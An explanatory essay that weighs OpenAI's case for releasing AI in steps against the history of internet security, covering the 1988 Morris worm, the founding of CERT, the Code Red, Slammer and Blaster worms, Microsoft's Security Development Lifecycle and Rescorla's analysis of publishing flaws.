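# Iterative deployment of AI compared with how internet security learned from attacks

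## The claim that releasing AI in steps makes it safer

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems to users in steps and using what the developer learns from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows it as a principle. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, counted it among the most important things the company had figured out. Drug makers and aircraft makers, by contrast, show that a product is safe before selling it. OpenAI argues that this approach can only go so far for AI, because much of what developers would want to know about a system's dangers comes to light only when people use it.

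OpenAI has offered the internet as a precedent. In its November 2025 essay *AI progress and recommendations*, the company argued that people had protected the internet by building a whole field of cybersecurity, with encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, rather than by relying on a single policy or company. The field did not remove the risk, but in OpenAI's words it "reduced it to a level society could live with", and people came to trust the network enough to build their economies on it. OpenAI wants something similar for AI and sees a large role for national governments in promoting it.

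OpenAI made that comparison to support what it called an AI resilience ecosystem, without mentioning iterative deployment in the essay. Someone can want standards and emergency teams for AI and still want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. RAND, an American research organisation, bases its case for resilience on how organisations deploy AI and on the society around it, and that case does not require early release. History links the two ideas, because much of cybersecurity developed in response to attacks on systems that people already used. If the internet became tolerable that way, releasing imperfect AI systems and repairing them looks normal.

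How tolerable the internet became is debatable. OpenAI's later policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists cybersecurity problems "that have persisted for decades", including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

### Four claims in one

The case for iterative deployment contains four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

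- Real use reveals failures that testing misses.
- Gradual release gives society time to adapt.
- Small steps avoid a sudden jump to a powerful system that nobody has practised on.
- Lessons from one system make the next one safer.

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that a developer can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that nobody can predict all the ways people will abuse a system. It still tested its models before release, and had spent more than six months on GPT-4, its newest model at the time. But it had already seen unexpected misuse of GPT-3, a model that generates text. In 2020 it gave outside developers access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let their software send requests to the model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had prepared its rules and detection work for the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. According to its *Lessons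 learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff then stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The academic test sets the company had relied on often did not resemble the misuse it saw.

This claim is probably the best supported of the four, but it is narrower than it sounds. GPT-3's users revealed kinds of misuse that happened often and that OpenAI could observe. A kind of misuse that happens only once and does great damage would not be preceded by small warnings like these.

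In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems generally smarter than humans, gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are still fairly low. Altman repeated the argument in 2026. OpenAI's new principles, quoted in Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), call for society to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

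A release gives society notice, though, and how much time that provides depends on how soon the next system arrives. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares AI with electricity and fire in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the company's foundation. After Edison's Pearl Street power station lit up Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code made it safe over decades. Making fire safe took millennia. Zaremba writes that AI differs in one critical respect, its speed, so society has to build the protections alongside the technology. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, had drawn a sharper conclusion in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory. He wrote that institutions adapt more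 slowly than AI advances, so we cannot count on existing systems alone to make AI turn out safe. Both men are friendly to OpenAI's general approach, but if they are right about speed, releasing systems in steps helps society adapt only if the steps come slowly enough for schools, courts and regulators to respond between them.

The worry about a sudden jump is that the first AI system people have real experience with could also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI proposed deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise what it called "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

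OpenAI has published some figures on whether lessons from one release carry forward to the next. By its own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. OpenAI said a main source of the gain in accuracy was answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong, which fits the theory that lessons pass from one system to the next. The 82% figure is harder to interpret because it also reflects the half-year of work before release, and OpenAI did not separate what it learned during that work from what it had learned from users.

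### The premise of continuous progress

OpenAI used to reason differently, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. It pictured AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If progress is discontinuous in this way, developers can learn little about that moment from today's systems, and the best they can do is practice for it by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave its initial decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early text generator, as an example. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes that account, as Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* reported.

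OpenAI now assumes that progress is continuous, with each system only somewhat more capable than the last and the first AGI one point in a long series. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company observed that people who expected a sudden jump saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

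The four claims depend to very different degrees on the premise that progress is continuous. Real use will reveal failures in today's chatbot whatever the next one is like, but the hope of avoiding a sudden jump and the hope that lessons will carry over depend almost entirely on continuous progress. A developer can choose how large a step to release but has much less control over how large a step a training run produces. If a run yields a far more capable system than the company expected, earlier careful releases will not have made that step smaller.

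The argument could fail even if its premise holds, because progress could stay smooth but become very fast. The 2023 essay acknowledged that an AGI able to speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, includes a danger threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model would meet it by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keeping that up for several months. Each step might be no larger than before, but the developer would have only about a month to learn from it. OpenAI expects that its current oversight practices would no longer be enough to identify and reduce new risks at that pace.

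Even for the ordinary case, OpenAI said in its March 2025 post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods.

### When OpenAI says it would hold back

OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, for instance by empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. According to the March 2025 post, OpenAI could place a model in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or keep it internal and release only the tools or technologies that the model had developed.

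The *Preparedness Framework*, revised a month later, turned this into rules for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The rules cover severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and OpenAI may then not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it opens a new route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

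For these dangers, OpenAI has adopted a safeguards-first policy that requires evidence of safety before release or before the next stage of training. According to a footnote, past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but significant safeguards may be necessary against severe harms that have never happened. However, the company may change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to a news report on the revision, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

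OpenAI had to apply the rules in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it told reporters that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Some Astra training continued where it met the stricter security requirements, but a significant number of other Astra jobs stayed paused. OpenAI also said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. A companion newsletter, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, said that this was not a pause on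 all research, training or products. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The warning about Astra came from OpenAI's own evaluations, before any customer had the model. The other event behind the slowdown, a security incident that also involved the AI company Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's internal testing as well. OpenAI may have learned from earlier releases, but public use of Astra played no part. That same September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, committed the company to working with the US Congress on mandatory national safety requirements tied to a model's capabilities.

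### Others who argue this way, and the charge against them

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, makes a similar argument from engineering. In a talk quoted in the post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he likens worrying today about the control of superhuman AI to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. He expects AI to become safe as cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement". In an interview with Time, he added that anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. The magazine's editors inserted a note there saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. LeCun's argument supports OpenAI's less directly than it appears to, because engineers can refine a turbojet on a test stand, and he is calm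 partly because he believes present language models are too weak to be a threat.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are closer to OpenAI on timing. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they favour building resilience over restricting who may develop the technology. In a November 2025 essay, OpenAI described a "normal technology" school of thought but applied it only to AI of roughly that year's capability, which it thought needed little new regulation. For superintelligence arriving at a speed humanity has not seen before, it thought typical regulation might not achieve much either and companies would have to work closely with governments. It considered a resilience ecosystem essential in both cases.

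Critics reply that iterative deployment is a deploy-first policy with a safety justification, in which a company releases a system before anyone has shown it to be safe, the public runs into the failures, and the repairs come afterwards. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* makes a mild version of this criticism, remarking that the new outlook "aligns well with their commercial strategy". A more severe criticism is that learning from failure stops working once a single failure can be too large to repair.

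### How software learns from attacks

An invented example can illustrate the cybersecurity routine that OpenAI admires. A company sells a program for running web shops, and ten thousand shops use it. When a customer looks up an order, the page's address ends in the order number, such as 5001. The programmers forgot to make the program check that the person requesting an order is the one who placed it, so anyone who changes 5001 to 5002 sees a stranger's name, home address and purchases.

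The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. It causes harm only through an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Here, the exploit can be a few lines of code that count upwards from 1 and save every page. As long as the people who could repair the flaw do not know about it, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to work on it.

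Suppose an honest customer mistypes a number, sees the wrong order and writes to the program's maker. Security people call this disclosure. By custom, the finder reports the flaw privately and waits, often around ninety days, before making it public. The maker uses that time to write a patch, which is a change to the software (here perhaps three lines long) that removes the vulnerability.

The patch protects a shop only after the shop installs it. Some shops will do so overnight. Others have no technical staff, or fear that the update will break something, and leave it for months. Meanwhile, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one, so the danger to a shop that is slow to update often rises on the day the patch comes out.

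It also repairs only one instance. The programmers may have forgotten the same check for invoices and returned goods. A structural fix changes the design to remove the whole class of vulnerabilities. For example, the maker could rebuild the program so that it refuses every request for a record unless the code states who may see it. If a programmer then forgot to state this, the page would fail to load and customers would quickly complain, but no records would leak.

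These steps form a learning loop. A failure occurs, people notice it, understand it, and repair it, and the repair reaches everyone exposed. The loop can break at any point. If a thief had mistyped the number, the maker might have heard nothing for years. Even when every step works, the repair doesn't help customers whose addresses a thief has already copied. Those customers had no say in the choice of software and may never learn about the failure.

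OpenAI's way of selling AI shortens the last step, getting a fix to users. It runs its models on its own servers, and in 2023 it said one reason was that this lets it watch for misuse, act on it and keep adding protections. When it changes a model there, every user gets the new version at once, with nothing to install. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, loses this advantage because it can't update the copies people have downloaded. In its March 2025 post, OpenAI also asks developers who plan to share weights widely to consider first how a malicious party could modify the model.

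## The Morris worm of 1988 and the first emergency response team

The internet had its first major attack in 1988, when it was still a research network of about 60,000 computers at universities, government laboratories and companies. Nobody managed the whole network, and each site looked after its own security, often through a researcher who ran the computers part-time. On the evening of Wednesday 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from machine to machine overnight and disrupted most of the major research centres in the United States. The government responded in part by creating the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first emergency team of the kind OpenAI now lists among the internet's protections.

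### What the worm did

A worm is a program that runs on its own and sends working copies of itself to other machines. Morris's worm searched each computer for the names of others, tried to break into those, and did the same from every machine it entered. It could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers that used the University of California, Berkeley's version of the UNIX operating system or one derived from it.

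Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped stop the worm and later studied its code. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), he reported that the worm contained no code meant to damage a system. It did harm because copies accumulated on the same machine until the machine slowed severely or crashed. Morris had included a check that was supposed to make surplus copies quit, but one copy in seven skipped the check, and on busy machines the check often failed.

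The same mistake led people to discover the worm. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that analyzed the worm, concluded that people noticed it and fought back because it overloaded their machines. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, included computer experts' warning that a slightly improved version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks. People completed the first step of the learning loop, noticing the failure, within hours largely because the attacker had made an error.

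Nobody had the job of counting the affected machines, and the usual figure of 6,000 began as a guess. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% "a pure guess". Some reporters applied it to the whole internet and arrived at 6,000. GAO objected that other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT, and cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network and estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford first estimated less than 5% of the network, which would be under 3,000 machines, and gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000 in a later paper. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) still gave about 6,000 without qualification.

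The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million, but the lower figure must be too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000. Most of that was staff time. The sites that used the software paid these costs, not the companies and programmers who had supplied it.

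### Four ways in

The worm had four ways of getting into a machine. Two exploited flaws in software, and two exploited the way sites controlled access.

One software flaw was in sendmail, the program that handled email on most of these machines. Its testing mode let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving computer would run them. Vendors and site managers often left this mode on because it helped them configure a complicated program. According to Eichin and Rochlis, several people had told Berkeley about the problem when it issued an earlier version of its system. The next version still had the mode on, and so did Sun's. Some sites, including a large MIT computing project, had turned it off.

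The other was a buffer overflow in finger, a small service that told people who was using a computer. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, called a buffer, for the input it expects. If the program does not check the input's length, anything too long runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the neighbouring memory. That memory often includes a record of where the computer should go when it finishes the current task. An attacker can write the excess so that it changes this record and makes the computer follow instructions hidden in the input. The worm managed this only on VAX machines, while on Suns the finger service crashed.

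The worm also guessed passwords. UNIX stored them in scrambled form in a file that every user could read, so the worm could scramble its guesses and look for a match without anyone noticing. It tried people's names, a built-in list of 432 words, and then the computer's own dictionary. Some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. The worm also used a feature that let users list trusted machines, from which UNIX would accept a login without a password, so it could often spread from one computer to its neighbours.

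Security specialists already knew about most of these weaknesses. A 1984 article on UNIX security, which Morris's father co-wrote, showed that simple guesses could open a significant share of accounts, and intruders had long abused the lists of trusted machines. Only the finger flaw seems to have been a zero-day, and it came from a standard routine that experienced programmers already knew was unsafe because it reads input without checking its length. Eichin and Rochlis note that nobody should have needed the routine after 1979.

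The worm only weakly supports the claim that real use reveals failures that testing misses. Users had already found and reported the sendmail flaw, but it remained in place. The attack added urgency and showed how far a program could get by combining several weaknesses that people had tolerated individually.

### Two days of repair

The defenders were mostly university programmers who knew one another. At Berkeley, Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley noticed an unusual load on a machine soon after 10 p.m. on Wednesday, about five hours after the release. Before midnight, researchers there knew that the worm was coming in through sendmail. At MIT's Media Lab, staff first took it for a local program that had run out of control, so they killed the stray copies and went out for dinner. When they understood what it was, they shut down their mail. One of them, Pascal Chesnais, posted a notice at 3:10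 a.m. saying that mail would stay off until someone worked out how to kill the virus and how to tell everyone "without using email".

The defenders' main difficulty was that they relied on the network that the worm was clogging. Morris telephoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 a.m. anonymously posted a warning with three steps for stopping the worm. One step dealt with the flaw in the finger program, which none of the defenders had yet found. But the message got stuck on overloaded and disconnected machines and reached MIT just before 6 a.m. on Saturday, when the crisis was over.

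Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first patch, for sendmail, at about 5:55 on Thursday morning, roughly 13 hours after the worm's release. The worm had to compile part of itself on each new computer, so as a stopgap he also advised people to rename the compiler. At Purdue, Spafford could not read the message at first because the worm had overloaded his machines, which he blamed on a recurring hardware fault. He saw it at 8:18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom were hearing of the worm for the first time.

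The sendmail patch closed only one of the worm's routes. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about 8 a.m. on Thursday and emailed his colleagues, who did not read the message for more than 12 hours. In the afternoon Purdue staff found that the worm was reinfecting machines they had patched. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the patch alone was not enough, but they had not announced it. At about 6 p.m. two Purdue programmers discovered the finger flaw for themselves, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the campus. An hour later Bill Sommerfeld at MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley. Bostic sent out patches for both flaws that evening, at 7:19 according to Spafford's chronology and 10:18 according to MIT's. They arrived corrupted at some sites, and many others did not get them until Friday.

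Three groups solved the same problem separately, and at least 11 hours passed between the first solution and a repair that anyone else could use. Some of the delay was self-inflicted, because many sites reacted by cutting off their mail or leaving the network altogether. Full disconnection protected machines that the worm had not yet reached, but Eichin and Rochlis call turning off mail a serious mistake. The worm could still get in by its other routes, and sites that relied on those machines to relay their mail also missed the warnings. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could exchange code through the night.

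By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm. This was fast for people who had never rehearsed such a response, and government staff played only a small part. Having the UNIX source code, the version of a program that people can read and alter, helped the quickest groups. Most vendors kept their source code secret, so their customers had to wait for fixes.

Sun reportedly published a fix within five days, but GAO heard that several vendors still had none more than a month later. Officials at one large vendor explained that a single repair could require about 12 patches for different machines, that each patch needed careful testing in case it opened a new hole, and that sending them to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. The company also did not know who some of its customers were. Part-time managers did not always install the patches they received.

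Later that autumn, intruders broke into computers through a flaw in FTP, a program for moving files between sites. Berkeley had issued a patch for the flaw in October, before the worm. Staff at the Mitre Corporation had patched many computers but missed the one that the intruders found. Livermore had patched its machines running Berkeley Unix, but the vendor of its other machines had not supplied a fix.

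By Friday morning the MIT and Berkeley teams had reconstructed the worm's source code. Both decided to keep it private, because anyone could have added a destructive line or two and released the worm again before sites had closed the holes. They still wanted to explain in detail how it worked, since they reasoned that building a new worm from a description takes far more skill than altering a finished one.

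### A team to call and a conviction

On 8 November about 50 people met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, to review the attack. They concluded that, with no formal arrangement in place, an "old-boy" network of UNIX experts had stopped the worm. Their top recommendation was a central place where site managers could report problems and get solutions. Lawrence Castro, a research chief, wrote in a letter passing on the recommendations that the group had agreed unanimously.

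According to Claims Journal, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had paid for the first part of the internet, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team", and on 14 November the agency's deputy director agreed with the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to start a team there. DARPA announced it in December. Spafford instead credits a break-in on 29 November that led the military to disconnect its network from the rest of the internet. The dates suggest that the worm led to the decision and that the break-in may have hurried the announcement.

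CERT began with five people in Pittsburgh and more than 100 outside specialists on call. Its role was to coordinate responses to emergencies, collect information about vulnerabilities and their fixes, and encourage sites to take precautions. DARPA (1988) also intended it as a prototype for other groups of computer users, and others soon followed. The Department of Energy began setting up its own centre in February 1989, and the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* describes several teams offering 24-hour service.

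A team like this could have told everyone on Thursday morning what Wang had found. CERT could do much less about the slower steps of the learning loop, because it had no authority and could only recommend that a vendor write a patch or that a site install one. GAO thought this was not enough and asked the White House science office to set up an interagency group to make security policy for the whole internet.

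The law was also untested. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to enter certain computers without authorisation and cause losses of $1,000 or more, but it did not define "access", and GAO doubted whether slowing a machine down would count as preventing its use. Morris did not deny writing the worm. He argued, among other things, that he had meant no damage and that the losses fell below the threshold. In January 1990 he became the first person convicted of a felony under the act. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

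The conviction established that the law covered worms, but its deterrent effect on other attackers is doubtful. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford counted fewer than a dozen people convicted of crimes involving malicious software, although tens of thousands of viruses and worms had been written since 1988.

### The flaw that stayed

Bostic repaired the finger program by replacing its unsafe reading routine with one that checks the length of its input. This protected only that program. The unsafe routine and others like it stayed in the standard library of C, the language UNIX was written in, and the formal C standard kept them. Soon after the attack, Spafford predicted that programmers would go on using these routines and might introduce new flaws as memories faded.

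Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford found that buffer overflows accounted for more than a quarter of reported flaws, and that perhaps three-quarters of all vulnerabilities came from simple failures to check input. Worms that spread through Windows computers from 2001 onwards also exploited overflows. The structural fix would have been to remove the unsafe routines or to write systems in a language that checks lengths automatically. Spafford thought the internet might well have been safer if the designers of UNIX had written it in Cobol, an old language for business software.

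The password weakness was fixed more successfully. By 2003 every modern variant of UNIX had moved the scrambled passwords into a file that only administrators could read. This was probably an easier change to make, because the few organisations that produced UNIX could make it once for everybody. Eliminating overflows meant changing the habits of every programmer who used C, and most of them would never be harmed by the break-ins that their code made possible.

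Spafford also criticized the emergency response. He wrote that CERT often published warnings weeks or months after they had appeared on public mailing lists, if at all, and that attackers regularly got into sites through flaws whose patches had been available for months. He thought the internet had become easier to attack by some measures. In 1988 the variety of operating systems had kept the worm out of at least 90% of the machines, and most operators were computing professionals. By 2003 the machines were much more alike, and most operators had little or no training.

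## The Windows worms of 2001 to 2003 and Microsoft's change of practice

By 2001 Windows ran on most personal computers and a large share of servers, so a single flaw in Microsoft's software could expose hundreds of thousands of machines. Over the next two years three worms, Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, exploited such flaws. All three used buffer overflows, as the Morris worm had on VAX machines in 1988. But this time researchers had found and reported each flaw, and Microsoft had published a patch, before the worm appeared.

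| Worm | Patch available | Main outbreak | Time between | Machines infected | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days | over 359,000 in 14 hours | about 37 minutes |
| Slammer | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | six months | at least 75,000, most within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | over 100,000 in the first week | about 9 minutes |

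In 1988 people had to guess how far the worm had spread. By 2001 researchers were watching large blocks of unused internet addresses. Much of the traffic arriving there comes from worms trying addresses at random, so researchers can estimate a worm's spread from the number of senders and the rate of attempts.

Counts of infected computers are still rough. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports about two million infected addresses over two weeks in August 2001, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten minutes. Many internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so one machine could be counted many times. Counts can also be too low. One network of sensors never detected more than about 106,000 machines spreading Blaster in a day, and another counted at most 208,000 suspect addresses during the outbreak, yet Microsoft reported that its removal tool had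 cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004. Researchers who compared the figures could not fully explain the gap.

### How the three worms spread

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's program for running websites. In its bulletin of 18 June, Microsoft (2001) thanked the security company eEye for reporting the flaw and urged every web server administrator to install the patch immediately. Moore, Shannon and Brown date the patch to 26 June, but on either date server owners had more than three weeks to install it before the worm spread widely.

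The first version of the worm, which appeared on 12 July, did little damage because its author made a mistake. Every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already reached. The attackers learned from this, and a week later someone released a version that gave each copy its own list. This small change was enough to cause the outbreak of 19 July.

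Slammer attacked SQL Server, Microsoft's database program. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for an answer, but Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, measured more than 55 million infection attempts a second about three minutes after the worm started spreading. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights.

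Within an hour many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. This eased the load on the networks but protected hardly any machines, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable one. Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to attacks this fast and that defences would have to be automatic. They also pointed out that a worm that stopped after ten minutes could have left 75,000 machines under an attacker's control, and that defenders would have needed hours or days to work out what had happened. In 1988 defenders had two days to find a repair while the worm was still spreading, but Slammer spread so fast that they could only use what they learned to prepare for later attacks.

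Blaster exploited a flaw in a component of Windows itself that let programs on different computers call on one another. Microsoft's announcement left out the technical details of the flaw. A researcher recalled on the blog Errata Security (2013) that his team worked out the missing details in an hour and had a rough working exploit about three hours later, so they knew that afternoon that a worm was coming. On 26 July another researcher published a working exploit on a public mailing list, and Blaster's author copied code directly from it. The worm also told infected machines to flood windowsupdate.com, an address associated with Microsoft's patches.

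No exploit for this flaw was publicly known when Microsoft announced it and released a patch. Attackers learned from the announcement where to look, and they exploited the flaw in less than four weeks.

### Why a six-month-old patch did not protect people

Many owners did not know they had the software. Moore and colleagues noticed that the number of machines spreading Code Red rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell as people went home. Companies leave their web servers on overnight, so the researchers suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running one. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default. Slammer also infected a small version of SQL Server that other companies built into their own products, so people could be running a Microsoft database without having bought one.

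Administrators who did know had reasons to wait. They had to install the original SQL Server patch by hand on each machine, and any patch can break something. In open-source projects, nearly 5% of security fixes have harmed the software and 7% have failed to close the hole completely. Alternatives to patching were unreliable too. For Code Red, an administrator could switch off the vulnerable feature, but Microsoft warned that Windows would switch it back on whenever anyone added or removed certain components.

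Owners also had weak incentives to hurry, since an infected computer often kept working while it attacked other people's. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected and checked whether the owners had installed the patch. In the last week of July the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 points a day, although the news was full of warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned as predicted. In mid-August owners in Britain had patched 66% of the infected machines and owners in China only 13%, so the warnings probably reached fewer owners outside the English-speaking world.

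Professionals could be ignorant and careless too. The researchers found that Microsoft owned the parts of the network with the most infected machines.

Slammer is a difficult case for the argument that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Its victims had six months' notice of the exact flaw and a free patch, but tens of thousands had not installed it. IT World Canada remarked at the time that human responses are notoriously slow.

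### What Microsoft changed

On 15 January 2002, six months after Code Red, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, Bill Gates, sent all full-time employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". He mentioned the previous year's viruses alongside the terrorist attacks of 11 September, and told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

In February the company stopped developing new features for Windows. It trained about 8,500 developers, testers and managers in security and had them search the existing code for flaws. Microsoft had planned for the work to take a month, but it took about two and cost an estimated $100 million.

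The search missed the flaw that Blaster would exploit, and Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to come out of this work, still contained it. However, Microsoft had built that version with a check that detects many overflows and shuts the program down before an attacker can take control, and this kept Blaster from infecting it.

In 2004 Microsoft turned the exercise into a permanent procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle. It became compulsory for products that people would use in businesses or connect to the internet, and it follows a product from start to finish:

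1. Training: developers take a security course every year.
2. Requirements: the product team gets an adviser from a central security group and agrees on the standards it will have to meet.
3. Design: the team lists every route by which outsiders can reach the program and works out how an attacker might use each one, an exercise called threat modelling. It switches off features that most users don't need.
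4. Writing the code: programmers avoid a list of banned routines, including the one that had let the Morris worm in through finger, and run tools that scan their code for common mistakes.
5. Verification: testers feed the program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it fails, and the team reviews older code again.
6. Release: the central group carries out a final review and can hold the product back.
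7. Response: after release, staff handle reports of new flaws, trace each to its cause and change the tools or the training so that other teams avoid it.

Steps one to six are a safeguards-first policy, since a team must show it has done the work before it may ship. The last step is a learning loop that continues after release. Microsoft used both approaches, and step four probably could not have contained the right list of banned routines if nobody had ever exploited them.

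By its own count, Microsoft issued 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in the first year after its release, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 in its first year. This suggests progress, though a bulletin can cover several flaws and Microsoft decided what to count.

Microsoft also changed how it got repairs to users. From October 2003 it released most patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so that administrators could plan for them instead of reacting to announcements at any time, though the schedule also let attackers plan. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update that pressed users to turn on automatic updates and switched on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections from outside. XP had included a simpler firewall since 2001, but Microsoft had left it off by default.

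The firewall kept worms from reaching most home computers, whether or not their owners had installed the latest patch, although it did not fix the flaws themselves. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager said that the company found few Blaster infections on machines with Service Pack 2 and that the vast majority of Service Pack 2 users had turned on automatic updates. Across all versions, though, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day. A year after the outbreak, researchers found the worm on about 90,000 separate parts of the internet. Nearly three-quarters of these had not been infected in 2003, so the worm was still spreading to new machines as owners cleaned up or retired the old ones.

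### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, tested the assumption that software grows safer as it ages because each repaired flaw leaves one fewer for attackers. He found little support for it.

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, starts from a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows. If the researcher publishes it along with a patch, some break-ins will follow, because attackers learn about it and many owners don't install the patch. Call this cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless attackers find the same flaw themselves, which happens with probability p. They would then exploit it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, until someone noticed and published it, and the cost C_pub would follow anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm from break-ins only if

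p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

The value of publishing a flaw depends on p, the chance that someone else will find it too. If a program has so many flaws that finding some barely reduces the supply, two people will rarely find the same one, so p is close to zero and publishing mostly causes break-ins. If the supply is running out, the rate of discovery should fall over time.

To look for such a fall, Rescorla used ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, as of May 2003. He selected the programs with the most recorded flaws and looked up their release dates, which left 1,391 flaws whose age he could estimate. He then followed four operating systems after their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None had a statistically reliable downward trend. He also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999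 group declined clearly.

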